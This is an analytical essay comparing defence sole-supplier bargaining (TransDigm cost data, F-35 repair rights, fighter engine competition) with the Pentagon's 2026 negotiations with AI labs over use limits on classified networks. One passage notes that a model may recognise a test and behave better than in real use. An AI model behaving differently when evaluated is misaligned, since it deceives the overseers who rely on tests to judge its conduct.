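Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense, argues that foreign competition, debt and takeovers were already consolidating the defence industry in the 1980s. She therefore rejects the usual account that the Pentagon destroyed its own bargaining position at a dinner in 1993. A 1989 study she cites estimated that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, mostly while defence spending was rising. By 1989, four companies had 97% of the fighter aircraft business.

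Statistical work supports Mullins on timing. Hensel (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation*, found that defence mergers were more closely correlated with mergers across the economy than with Pentagon spending. Using 45 years of data, Greenfield and Brady found that defence budgets and economy-wide mergers both helped predict the share of the four largest contractors, but the Pentagon's support for mergers from 1993 to 1997 did not significantly improve the prediction. That policy covered only five of the 45 years, so their test could have missed a moderate effect. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them avoid warranted antitrust challenges.

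Mullins thinks the government's loss of its own expertise mattered more than the loss of suppliers. Between 1989 and 1999, the Pentagon halved the workforce that buys weapons and manages contracts. Her clearest example is Fort Eustis, an army base in Virginia that hired a Northrop subsidiary in 1982 to provide food, laundry, transport and maintenance. Northrop bid $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees, but under the cost-plus contract the work ended up costing $600,000 more than government employees would have. By the time the contract expired, the base had lost the staff who used to do these jobs, so it could no longer offer to do the work more cheaply itself.

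The army gave up its outside option, so it could no longer refuse every bidder, no matter how many there were.

Staff cuts could also have produced the contract changes Carril and Duggan measured. They cite research by Patrick Warren, who argues that overworked contracting officers use more uncompetitive and cost-plus contracts. Department-wide cuts would not explain why the change was largest in the markets the mergers affected most, unless the cuts were also deepest there. The mergers and the lost staff were therefore probably separate problems. Mullins does not estimate how much a larger workforce would have saved, so her argument that it mattered more relies on historical evidence.

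### Monopsony in defence and in AI

A monopsonist's power depends on its suppliers having nowhere else to sell. Suppose weapons makers will supply *q* units if the price is *q* each, and the government values each extra unit at 12 − *q*. In a competitive market, the price would be 6 and the government would buy 6 units. If the government is the only buyer, it does better by buying only 4 units, because suppliers will then accept a price of 4.

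Suppose the suppliers then merge into one company. If it could set the price itself, it would sell the same 4 units for 8 each. Greenfield and Brady use this standard model of bilateral monopoly to show that bargaining could settle on any price between 4 and 8. The merger would probably raise the price from 4, but the government might still pay no more than the competitive price of 6.

If the suppliers can also sell as much as they like to commercial customers at 6, none of them will sell to the government for less, and the government can no longer lower the price by buying fewer units. It has lost its monopsony power even though it is still the only buyer of weapons.

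Frontier labs depend on government sales much less than Lockheed Martin did in the 1990s. They earn only a few percent of their revenue from government, and they can sell computing time that the Pentagon doesn't use to other customers. If buyer power restrained the merged weapons makers, it should restrain the labs much less. The threat of losing future contracts is also weaker, although the Pentagon's growing AI budget makes it more serious than their current revenue would indicate. The government still has this kind of buyer power over companies such as Palantir, which earns about half its revenue from government.

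The supply-chain risk designation partly makes up for this weakness because it threatens a lab's commercial sales. The Pentagon didn't need such a measure against a weapons maker that depended on Pentagon business for most of its income.

A lab that competes for business customers has public prices, so an official can see what others pay for the same model, whereas a nuclear submarine has no commercial price. This protects the government against overcharging even without buyer power. Commercial demand gives the government little help with limits on weapons use, because few commercial customers want a model that selects targets, and a lab doesn't lose their business by forbidding it. Some customers and employees may prefer a lab that forbids it.

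The defence estimates cannot be used to predict how much terms would change in AI. Carril and Duggan's data had an average concentration index of about 645, weighted by the number of contracts. Two labs sharing the most demanding classified work equally would have an index of 5,000, and if one left, the index would rise to 10,000. Applying the estimated effect to that increase would raise uncompetitive awards by about 170 percentage points, which is impossible. Carril and Duggan also left out classified contracts, which were only 1.4% of Pentagon contract dollars in the period they studied but are the ones at issue between the Pentagon and the labs.

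A weapons programme can last for decades, so a merger may remove a bidder from a competition that happens once in a generation. AI labs release new models every few months, so a government that has kept its systems open to several labs can hold the competition again. A temporary loss of suppliers therefore does less harm in AI, provided officials can judge the new models and switch to them.

Mullins's argument about expertise therefore probably applies to AI more directly than the merger estimates do. A government without people who understand the models has to rely on the lab's account of what they can do. It will also find it harder to write a test, or to recognise when a rival's model is good enough to switch to. Without such staff, the government would have little basis for choosing between suppliers even if there were more of them.

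## Oversight and leverage with sole defence suppliers

Carril and Duggan had no systematic data on quality, and their contract records could not show how suppliers respond when officials ask for information. Auditors have examined both, usually one contractor at a time. Most of their cases involve information the buyer wanted and the seller preferred to withhold, so they are much more relevant to assurance terms than to use limits. Auditors also tend to investigate where someone has already complained, so their cases are probably worse than average.

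### Fewer suppliers for each weapon

The number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that contract directly with the government, fell from 51 to five during the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (February 2022). The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The report also counts the American suppliers of each type of weapon.

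| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The fall from 51 contractors to five exaggerates the change, since the five largest still received less than a third of Pentagon contract dollars in 2000. The counts by weapon type are more useful, because a military that needs missiles cannot buy ships instead. In six of the ten types the Pentagon listed, the whole decline came before 1998. But these counts can miss new firms. The Pentagon named only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as makers of launch vehicles, although SpaceX was already launching military satellites by 2020.

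The Department of Defense acknowledged that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices, which fits the evidence from the 1990s mergers. It also worried that consolidation would make key supplies scarce and give contractors less reason to innovate or perform well.

The Pentagon cannot block a merger itself, but it assesses deals that could affect its suppliers and makes recommendations to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, which can seek to stop a deal or attach conditions. In 2022 it promised closer scrutiny of further mergers, though this would not restore the ten missile makers already lost. It was also concerned about vertical mergers, in which a firm buys one of its own suppliers and may then withhold the component from competitors. The nearest equivalent in AI is a cloud company that makes its own models and hosts its rivals',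 as Amazon and Google do.

### When officials can demand a supplier's costs

When only one company bids, an official has no rival offer to compare with the price. The US Truth in Negotiations Act partly remedies this by requiring a company that wants a contract above a certain value to hand over its cost or pricing data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. The official can then work out how much of the price is profit. The threshold was $750,000 until July 2018, when it rose to $2 million.

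The rule does not apply if there is adequate price competition, if a law or regulation sets the price, if the government grants a waiver, or if the product is a commercial item. The commercial-item exception is based on the assumption that private customers have already tested the price. Congress defined commercial items broadly in the 1990s so that agencies could buy ordinary goods quickly. According to the Department of Defense, these items made up 30% to 50% of its purchases in the early 2000s and have made up more than 88% of new awards since 2011.

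Agencies buy most commercial items competitively, so exempting these items from certified cost data usually does little harm. But a commercial product can have only one maker, and then the official has neither a rival offer nor the seller's costs. On contracts below the threshold for certified data, officials may ask for uncertified cost data, but no rule obliges the company to provide it before it gets the contract.

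A government buying a frontier model loses little by not seeing the lab's costs, because businesses buy similar models at published prices. It has more to lose from commercial sellers' habit of withholding detailed technical information. The Department of Defense thought this practice increased its risk of depending on a single vendor for critical parts of its weapons. Closed AI models are sold on similar terms, since customers can use the model but learn little about how the lab trained it.

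### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm makes specialised aircraft parts, and its strategy includes buying companies that are the only makers of their parts. About a third of its sales in 2017 came from the defence market. After three members of Congress wrote to complain, the Pentagon's internal watchdog examined 47 parts that the military bought under 113 contracts between 2015 and 2017.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) treated a profit of up to 15% of cost as reasonable and found that TransDigm had exceeded it on 46 of the 47 parts. Profits on those 46 parts ranged from 17% to 4,451%. The military paid $26.2 million for them, and the auditors counted $16.1 million of that as excess profit, although the officials who agreed to the prices had followed the rules.

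The auditors looked closely at one contract for each part. Officials had asked for cost data on 16 of these contracts, and TransDigm refused 15 times. It complied on the one contract that was above the legal threshold and had no exception. That was also the only contract with a profit the auditors found reasonable, at 11%. The only other contract above the threshold was for a commercial item, so the law didn't require cost data. One contract is too few to prove that cost data keep prices down, but the result is consistent with the law's purpose.

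TransDigm was the only maker of 13 of the 15 parts for which it refused to provide cost data. Officials had to either buy the parts without that data or leave the military without them, and at least five officials said the need was too urgent to wait.

Some of the other contracts had several bidders, but the others planned to buy the part from TransDigm and resell it, so TransDigm could set the price whoever won. A government could likewise overestimate competition in AI if it counted every cloud and software company that offers one lab's model as a separate supplier.

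Inside Defense reports that TransDigm repaid the $16.1 million. A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021), covered contracts from January 2017 to June 2019. Officials had asked for cost data on 26 parts and received it for two. The auditors found at least $20.8 million in further excess profit. Most of the period they covered came before the first audit was published, so the second cannot show whether the refund changed the company's behaviour.

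The auditors themselves obtained cost data for 152 of the 153 contracts, which TransDigm had mostly refused to give its customers. The company probably complied because the auditors had the backing of a congressional committee and did not need to buy anything from it. This supports giving the testing of AI models to a body that does not depend on using them. However, the auditors got their data after the government had paid, and a government would want to know about a model's failures before deploying it.

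BloombergQuint's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* quotes TransDigm's reply that the auditors had found no wrongdoing and that calculating profit as a share of cost was misleading. A part that costs $100 to make and sells for $4,551 yields a profit of 4,451% of cost, or about 98% of revenue. Using revenue makes the profit look smaller but doesn't change the price.

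The 15% limit is more open to dispute. The DoD Office of Inspector General chose it because it is the highest profit rate in federal rules for various contract types, and a company that makes parts in small batches may need more. But the 2019 figures imply that the parts cost TransDigm about $8.8 million. Even if the company had been entitled to a 100% profit on those costs, the military would have overpaid by more than $8 million.

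Neither audit shows how common such pricing is. For the second, a House committee chose contracts worth between $200,000 and $250,000 or between $600,000 and $750,000, just below two regulatory thresholds, where a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be most likely to keep its contracts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that the problems were not limited to TransDigm, and by 2021 it could cite 23 years of audits with similar findings. Congress left out both legal changes that the Pentagon proposed for the 2021 defence authorisation act, one of which would have required companies to supply uncertified cost data when officials could not otherwise judge a price.

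### Who may repair an F-35

A government can repair its own weapons, or hire someone other than the maker to do it, only if it has the technical data and the right to use it. These rights depend mostly on who paid for development. The Pentagon can freely use designs that it funded entirely, but has narrower rights to anything a contractor developed with its own money. It is also entitled to the data it needs for maintenance, except for "detailed manufacturing or process data". Officials and contractors often disagree about where maintenance ends and manufacturing begins.

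The F-35 fighter, made by Lockheed Martin, shows how dependence on a sole supplier can hinder repairs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated data rights in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025). Military maintainers told GAO that they could not fix the aircraft's serious corrosion problems without the contractor, and that the contractor had too few people to respond quickly. In 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the military's repair depots could handle only 44 of the aircraft's 68 core components. GAO found that year that more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair.

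Technical data were only part of the problem. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. The programme office mainly blamed years of prioritising spending on new aircraft over spare parts and repair shops. Some of the latest drop came from accepting new jets that could not yet fly missions because their software was late.

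The government helped to create its own dependence. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, argues in *The F-35 and the Captured State* that compliant Pentagon officials gave Lockheed control of the data in lopsided contracts. GAO offers a milder explanation, that the Pentagon often preferred at the time to have contractors maintain its weapons and so bought less data. Either way, the best time to ask for the data was before 2001, while Lockheed and Boeing were still competing to build the aircraft. GAO recommended in 2014 that the programme work out which data it needed, and the programme released its strategy in July 2025.

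GAO also studied the F/A-18 fighter, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. All five programmes depended on a single supplier for some maintenance, but GAO chose them because earlier reports described data problems, so they are weak evidence about weapons in general. A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes is better evidence. Half of those that replied had gaps in their data or rights that hindered competition or their ability to do their own repairs.

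Small gaps in the Navy's ability to repair its own equipment can have large effects. For over a decade the Navy has failed to buy the rights to some radio-frequency cables on the F/A-18, so maintainers take them from grounded aircraft. When a crane motor broke on a Littoral Combat Ship, a qualified repair company would not finish the job unless the motor's maker was present. The Navy waited two and a half weeks for someone to come, which shipyard officials considered quick.

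The Army never obtained full rights to the basic Stryker vehicle, and in 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the manufacturer, without competition, for about $534 million. The Army had earlier held a competition to fit the Stryker with a new gun, in which it gave higher ratings to bidders who offered more data rights, and it got a complete technical package. The gun was a smaller project, and a company that had not designed the vehicle had less to protect, but asking for the rights during the competition probably mattered too.

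A government that receives the data still has to check them. Two people on the F/A-18 programme inspect 5% of the items in each delivery and send the whole delivery back if they find an error. They reject about 80% of deliveries because the contractor has put improper restrictions on the documents. An agency overseeing AI could face the same problem if a lab gave it thousands of pages of test results and it had two people to read them.

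The AI equivalent of a drawing might be access for government testers, a record of known failures, or notice before the lab changes a model. The Stryker case suggests that a government should score bids partly on such terms while several labs are still competing. Bargaining theory suggests the same remedy for hold-up, and the Pentagon had a good opportunity to use it when it signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026.

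### Targets the supplier already meets

The Pentagon has also tried to pay Lockheed for better results. Its F-35 maintenance contracts from 2020 to 2023 included bonuses that depended partly on how often an aircraft could fly all its missions. In 2023, Lockheed could earn part of the bonus for the Marine Corps' F-35B once that rate reached 24.5%, although the Marines wanted 75%. For the Air Force's version, the bonus started at 52%, while the Air Force wanted 72%.

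The contracts also allowed the two sides to adjust the measured rate for problems that were not Lockheed's fault, such as maintenance the military had put off. In the last quarter of 2023, for example, adjustments raised the F-35B's rate from 18.8% to 38.2%, which took Lockheed from no bonus to more than half of the available bonus. GAO found the adjustments consistent with the contract, but estimated that they increased these bonuses from about $30 million to $55 million over the four years.

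Officials told GAO that the targets were low because the contractor had "a lot of leverage" and considered the military's own goals impossible, the services and foreign partners wanted different things, and the programme had to sign contracts on time. The 2024 contract fits their account, although officials who have agreed to poor terms have a reason to stress the other side's leverage. The contract dropped the mission rates and rewarded Lockheed for how often a base had the parts it needed, with a target of 77% when the latest result was 76%.

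Sole suppliers do not always perform poorly. Pratt & Whitney, the only maker of the F-35's engine, has met its maintenance targets since 2022, after GAO had criticised its work. Audits and public attention may therefore partly substitute for competition. Pratt & Whitney has done less well on new engines, and all 123 it delivered in 2024 were late.

A government negotiating safety tests with a lab it cannot replace may end up with tests the lab already knows it can pass. The lab would then meet its assurance terms while the government learned very little. The lab might also understand best which results were unfair to it, as Lockheed did when adjusting the rates.

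The government owns the F-35's spare parts until someone installs them, but it does not have a full record of how many it has bought or where they are. Congress has since required the defence secretary, through the defence act for fiscal 2026, to ensure that F-35 contractors hand over the information needed to account for government property. Yet during 2026, according to GAO, officials making some counts of this property still relied on data that the contractors gave them at each site. An earlier law requires the Air Force and Navy to take over management of the aircraft's maintenance by October 2027, which would give the government more staff who know how to maintain it.

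### A price without an agreement

In November 2016 the Pentagon stopped negotiating with Lockheed over the ninth batch of F-35s and set the price itself. After 14 months of talks, it ordered 57 aircraft for $6.1 billion, at 3.7% less per aircraft than the previous batch (Defense News, *Pentagon moves forward unilaterally on $6.1B contract for ninth F-35 lot*, 2016). An industry source called it the largest contract the department had ever imposed in this way.

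The two sides had already agreed on the number of aircraft, their configuration and the scope of work, and Lockheed was close to delivering the first aircraft. Lockheed had also spent its own money, and IndustryWeek's *Lockheed Gets a $6.1 Billion Award for F-35s. It's Not Happy* (2016) puts its potential cash exposure on this batch and the next at about $950 million. It could hardly walk away, especially as the F-35 brought in 23% of its revenue. Lockheed said it was disappointed and would consider its options.

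Lockheed then did not appeal to the contract appeals board within the 90 days allowed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clock Runs Out on F-35 Lot 9 Appeal*. In 2017 it accepted the Pentagon's offer as part of a mutual agreement but would not disclose the conditions, the magazine reported. The government may have given something in return, so it is hard to say how much the government won. The 3.7% cut doesn't show this either, because aircraft usually get cheaper as a factory builds more of them.

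The Pentagon was able to impose a price on Lockheed, but it has struggled for more than a decade to get the F-35 data it needs from the company. A buyer can set a price by deciding what to pay, but the supplier holds the technical data, and officials who order a company to provide data must also be able to tell whether anything is missing. A government facing a reluctant AI lab would therefore probably find it easier to make the lab lower its price than to make it give access to its model.

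### Two makers of fighter engines

The Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters originally used the same engine, Pratt & Whitney's F100. The F100 wore out quickly and had a fault that forced pilots to shut it down and restart it in flight. The Air Force and Congress provided $115.5 million to start work on a rival engine from General Electric. The two companies then competed for a share of the orders every year from 1984 to 1994, a contest that became known as the Great Engine War (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

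Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force* reports that General Electric won 54% of the engines for fiscal 1986 and 56% for 1987. But Pratt & Whitney took 55% for 1988 (Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*). Both companies stayed in the competition, though neither could count on the next year's orders.

Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, found great improvements in the engines' handling, durability and support costs. They credited several factors, including the low technical risk of modifying existing engines, so competition does not account for all of the improvement.

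Competition also improved the warranty, which resembles an assurance term because a manufacturer that must pay when its product fails has a reason to test it properly. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition*, an audit of the first award, found that General Electric offered a better warranty if the Air Force split the order than if it gave one company everything. This is some of the most direct evidence that a second supplier can get a government more than a lower price, though it comes from a single competition.

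The savings are less certain. Splitting the first order cost more than giving it all to either company, and the Air Force accepted this partly because it expected to save money in later rounds. It estimated savings of $3 billion over 20 years, but nobody has been able to establish whether it achieved them. GAO later reported that Air Force figures from the first four years of F-16 engine competition showed savings of at least 10%, but these were also projections.

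### The cost of keeping a rival

A second supplier means paying for two designs, two production lines and two sets of spare parts, and each company makes fewer units and so learns more slowly. The government argued over these costs when it considered a second engine for the F-35. GAO estimated in 2007 that continuing to develop one would cost an extra $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that competition would have to save 10.3% to 12.3% to recover that cost. Based on past engine competitions, GAO thought it reasonable to expect savings of that size.

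Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics* describes two further studies that disagreed. The Pentagon's own analysts expected no net savings, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, an independent research organisation working for the Pentagon, calculated that competition would need to save about 18%. All three groups had access to the same evidence from the 1980s, so they differed mainly over what it implied for a new engine.

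The Pentagon stopped requesting money for a second F-35 engine in its 2007 budget, but Congress kept funding it until 2010. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) records the Pentagon's estimate that the engine would cost another $2.9 billion through 2016. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2011. A shortage of engines from Pratt & Whitney, the remaining supplier, later grounded more than 40 F-35s at one point. A second supplier might have filled the gap, but it might also have had shortages.

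With AI, adding a supplier mainly adds oversight work, because rival labs have already paid to build their models. Each lab's model needs its own security approval and tests, and further checks after every update, so a testing team that covers four suppliers can give each only a quarter of the time it could give one. If a government adds suppliers without adding testers, its officials could find it easier to demand tests but harder to run them.

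### What a buyer can test for itself

A sole AI supplier can withhold less information from the government than a sole parts maker can. Officials who wanted to know what TransDigm spent on a part had to ask the company. But once a model is installed on a government network, they can test for themselves whether it misidentifies vehicles in drone footage, and the lab has no easy way to stop them. This should make oversight of AI somewhat easier than the defence record suggests.

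The government cannot learn from its own tests what data the lab trained the model on, how the model behaves without its safeguards, or which failures other customers have reported. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, and the lab's internal records would be the best place to look for evidence of this. A lab with no rivals could withhold all this information, just as TransDigm withheld its cost data.

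TransDigm could refuse officials' requests for its data, even though it earned about a third of its sales from defence, because they needed a particular part that no other company made, often urgently. Frontier labs earn a far smaller share from government, so officials would have even less leverage over them. The labs' other customers may be more useful. A bank or hospital that buys a model also wants to know when it fails, and a lab that has already written up its test results for these customers loses little by showing them to a government.

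## The Pentagon's 2026 negotiations with the AI labs

Military buyers paid TransDigm's prices because they needed a part urgently and no other company made it. In February 2026 the Pentagon depended on Anthropic in much the same way. Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks, and by early March American forces were using it in a war with Iran. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic anyway and reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day.

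### From equal awards to an ultimatum

Anthropic first reached classified work through Palantir. In late 2024, the two companies partnered to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud, according to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a one-year contract in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), and on 14 July the CDAO announced the four equal awards.

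Anthropic had no general objection to military work. Biddle found that all four contracts covered prototypes for uses that included warfighting and intelligence. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. To his knowledge, the two exceptions had never held back the military's use of Claude.

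The other three labs' models ran only on unclassified systems. For that work, all three lifted the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. One person close to the talks thought the "all lawful use" standard hardly mattered there, because staff would mostly use the models to make slides. But the Pentagon wanted the same standard on classified networks, where it could matter a lot.

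Negotiations with Anthropic had been difficult for months when the Pentagon's threat to cut off the company became public in mid-February. Officials argued that the boundaries of the two exceptions were unclear and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a company. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and wanted only to exclude two broad categories of use.

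The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom Kahn quotes, made a comparison that favours the Pentagon, saying nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. The comparison fits Amodei's exception for mass surveillance better than his exception for fully autonomous weapons. Aircraft makers do state the conditions under which their products are safe to fly, and Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons is close to a warning of that kind. His objection to mass surveillance is different, because he expects AI to be very good at it. Rozenshtein also thought that Congress should set these rules, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive haggling in private.

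The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could tell if the Pentagon was keeping to the limits. One person familiar with the talks doubted the company's claim that it could see enough of the military's work to judge. Another said that Anthropic could, and that the company was confident the Pentagon was following its policies. If the doubter was right, the limits depended mainly on the Pentagon's good faith and would have restricted it little in practice. It would then be harder to explain how fierce the dispute was by operational need alone.

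### The last week of February

On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei in Washington and gave him until Friday to drop the exceptions. Otherwise Hegseth would cancel the contract and designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply an unrestricted version of Claude. Amodei publicly refused on Thursday and promised a smooth handover to another supplier if the Pentagon decided to leave.

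On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Late that evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had agreed to put its models on the classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). The Pentagon had been discussing classified work with OpenAI, Google and xAI before the deadline, so it already had potential replacements for Anthropic.

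The talks with Anthropic continued for a few more days. The formal letter of designation arrived on 4 March, the same day that Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, told Anthropic by email that "we are very close here" to agreeing on language. Anthropic later included the email in a court filing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. On 5 March Michael, who had earlier called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex", posted that no negotiation was active.

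Anthropic has given way to commercial pressure on other matters. Kahn notes that, in the same month, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety controls. Its head of research, Jared Kaplan, explained that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

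That promise restricted Anthropic's main business, while the two use limits put at risk a contract worth at most $200 million. A company that dropped the commitments that cost it the most revenue and kept the others would behave the same way. This reading is weaker because Hegseth had threatened far more than the contract, and Kahn wrote that the designation could "eviscerate" Anthropic's growth. Still, Anthropic may have doubted that the designation would survive in court or reach most of its customers.

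Anthropic's staff gave it another reason to hold firm, since outside commentators expected some of them to resign if it gave in. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that Anthropic may also have feared setting a bad example for later versions of Claude, which learn about their own character partly from news coverage of Claude. In the bargaining model, both reasons raise *c*, the lab's cost of dropping the limit, and the Pentagon could not easily have known how high it was.

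### What the other labs accepted

xAI agreed first. A senior official told Axios that one lab was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and a person familiar with the talks identified it as xAI. The official was confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, but people close to those talks told Axios that the outcome was much less certain. Executives at both companies shared some of Amodei's concerns.

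Google signed about two months after OpenAI. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) dates the first reports of Google's deal to the week of 1 May. Google's terms for classified work are not public. By September the government had released one contract covering classified networks, OpenAI's, and Biddle's publication was still waiting for the others.

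The Washington Examiner's headline put the number of firms in the May announcement at six, DW put it at seven, and the War Department itself names eight. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Oracle joined a few hours after the first press release, which explains part of the difference. A Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that some of the eight already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The announcements gave no prices or availability dates for the models, so an "agreement" in May did not necessarily mean a working model that month.

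| Supplier | Standard for classified use | Limits made public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "any lawful use" | Its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon rejected |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | "All lawful use" at any level | None |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | A weapons clause that follows existing rules, a clause on surveillance of Americans, cloud-only supply and its own safety software |
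| Google | "Lawful operational use" | None |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | None |

The companies in the last two rows may have private limits. However, the standard in the table comes from the department's own release, and Oracle (2026) also described the purpose of its agreement simply as "lawful use". Chip and cloud companies have less reason to set limits, since many of them mainly supply the machines that run other firms' models.

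Based on public evidence, no rival obtained the limits Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI obtained a weaker limit on weapons and a fairly similar one on surveillance. One rival had accepted all of the Pentagon's terms before the dispute reached a crisis, which made it easier for the Pentagon to insist on them with the others.

### OpenAI's terms and their critics

OpenAI maintains that it gave up nothing important. It says it has Anthropic's two red lines and a third, against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It considers its agreement stronger than Anthropic's original contract because it enforces the red lines with technology as well as words. OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* points out the oddity that sceptics start from: OpenAI claimed the two restrictions Anthropic had been fighting for while accepting the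 standard Anthropic had rejected.

The weapons clause applies only where existing rules require human control. The main Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. A fully autonomous weapon that complied with the directive would therefore appear to comply with the clause. Anthropic wanted to exclude such a weapon even if it was legal. On the night of the deal, Altman summarized the agreement as requiring "human responsibility for the use of force", which a commander can have without choosing the target.

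*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) questions OpenAI's claim that its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing. The extracts that OpenAI published support this doubt. They give a date for Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing weapons before use. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If the department rewrote its policy to require less human control, the contract would seem to require less too. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and an unpublished clause could settle the matter.

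Its other argument, that cloud-only supply rules out fully autonomous weapons, goes too far. Keeping the model off drones and other devices makes such weapons less practical, since an enemy can jam a drone's connection to a data centre, but a model in a data centre could still select targets and send them to a weapon that remains connected.

The surveillance terms changed within days. The contract as first published barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which did not rule out constrained monitoring. The 2 March version bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data. SiliconANGLE reported on 3 March, citing Axios' sources, that the two sides had not yet formally signed that version.

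A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card." For example, an analyst might search a large collection of foreign communications that also contains messages from thousands of Americans. The clause may not apply, however much the search reveals about those Americans, because the analyst did not set out to monitor them. The more specific ban on "deliberate tracking" has the same gap.

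OpenAI also says that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) will not use its services without a new agreement. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman says they would need "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, since it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. OpenAI's page gives his doubt some support, because it describes the exclusion as something the department "affirmed" but does not include it in the new contract language it quotes.

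The technical controls may matter more than this wording. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the software that screens requests and blocks forbidden ones, and that engineers with security clearances will work alongside the military. If so, OpenAI has some ability to detect and block violations, whereas a contractual ban alone relies on somebody reporting them. OpenAI may not keep that discretion for long, because a software update that blocks a new type of request could count as the kind of interference that agencies must now prevent under NSPM-11.

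A released document also suggests that the Pentagon wanted much weaker controls, because in it the department asks for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that the document was an early draft and that the department had agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, so the release of a draft would be surprising, although agencies do sometimes release the wrong document. If OpenAI's account is accurate, this is the clearest known case in these negotiations of a lab getting a term that the Pentagon wanted removed.

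Anthropic's limits covered more, but OpenAI's may be easier to enforce. OpenAI's claim that its agreement has "more guardrails" than any earlier one is defensible if it refers to the number of safeguards, but much harder to defend if it refers to what the Pentagon may lawfully do with the model.

Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI. On 27 February the Pentagon had just lost its only approved frontier model and needed a replacement in the middle of a crisis, so it was unusually impatient to reach a deal. The tighter surveillance language came within three days, after a public backlash. OpenAI describes that language as a clarification of what both sides already believed. The timing is equally consistent with OpenAI needing something to show its users and the Pentagon having little reason to refuse, since it already regards mass surveillance of Americans as illegal.

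### Replacing Claude

Before the deadline, one official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. In March, insiders thought Claude "vastly better for warfare" than any other model and estimated that its rivals might need months to come close. Some officials privately believed that Anthropic was a big reason the United States was perhaps six to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence.

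The Pentagon planned to remove Claude by the end of August, six months after the break. The process ran as follows.

| Date in 2026 | State of the replacement |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Claude is the only frontier model on classified networks |
| 1 May | Eight companies have agreements for classified networks, some still unfinished |
| June | The department is testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements |
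| 31 August | Planned end of the use of Claude; Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform |
| 10 September | About 90% of classified work has moved, and all of Maven |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

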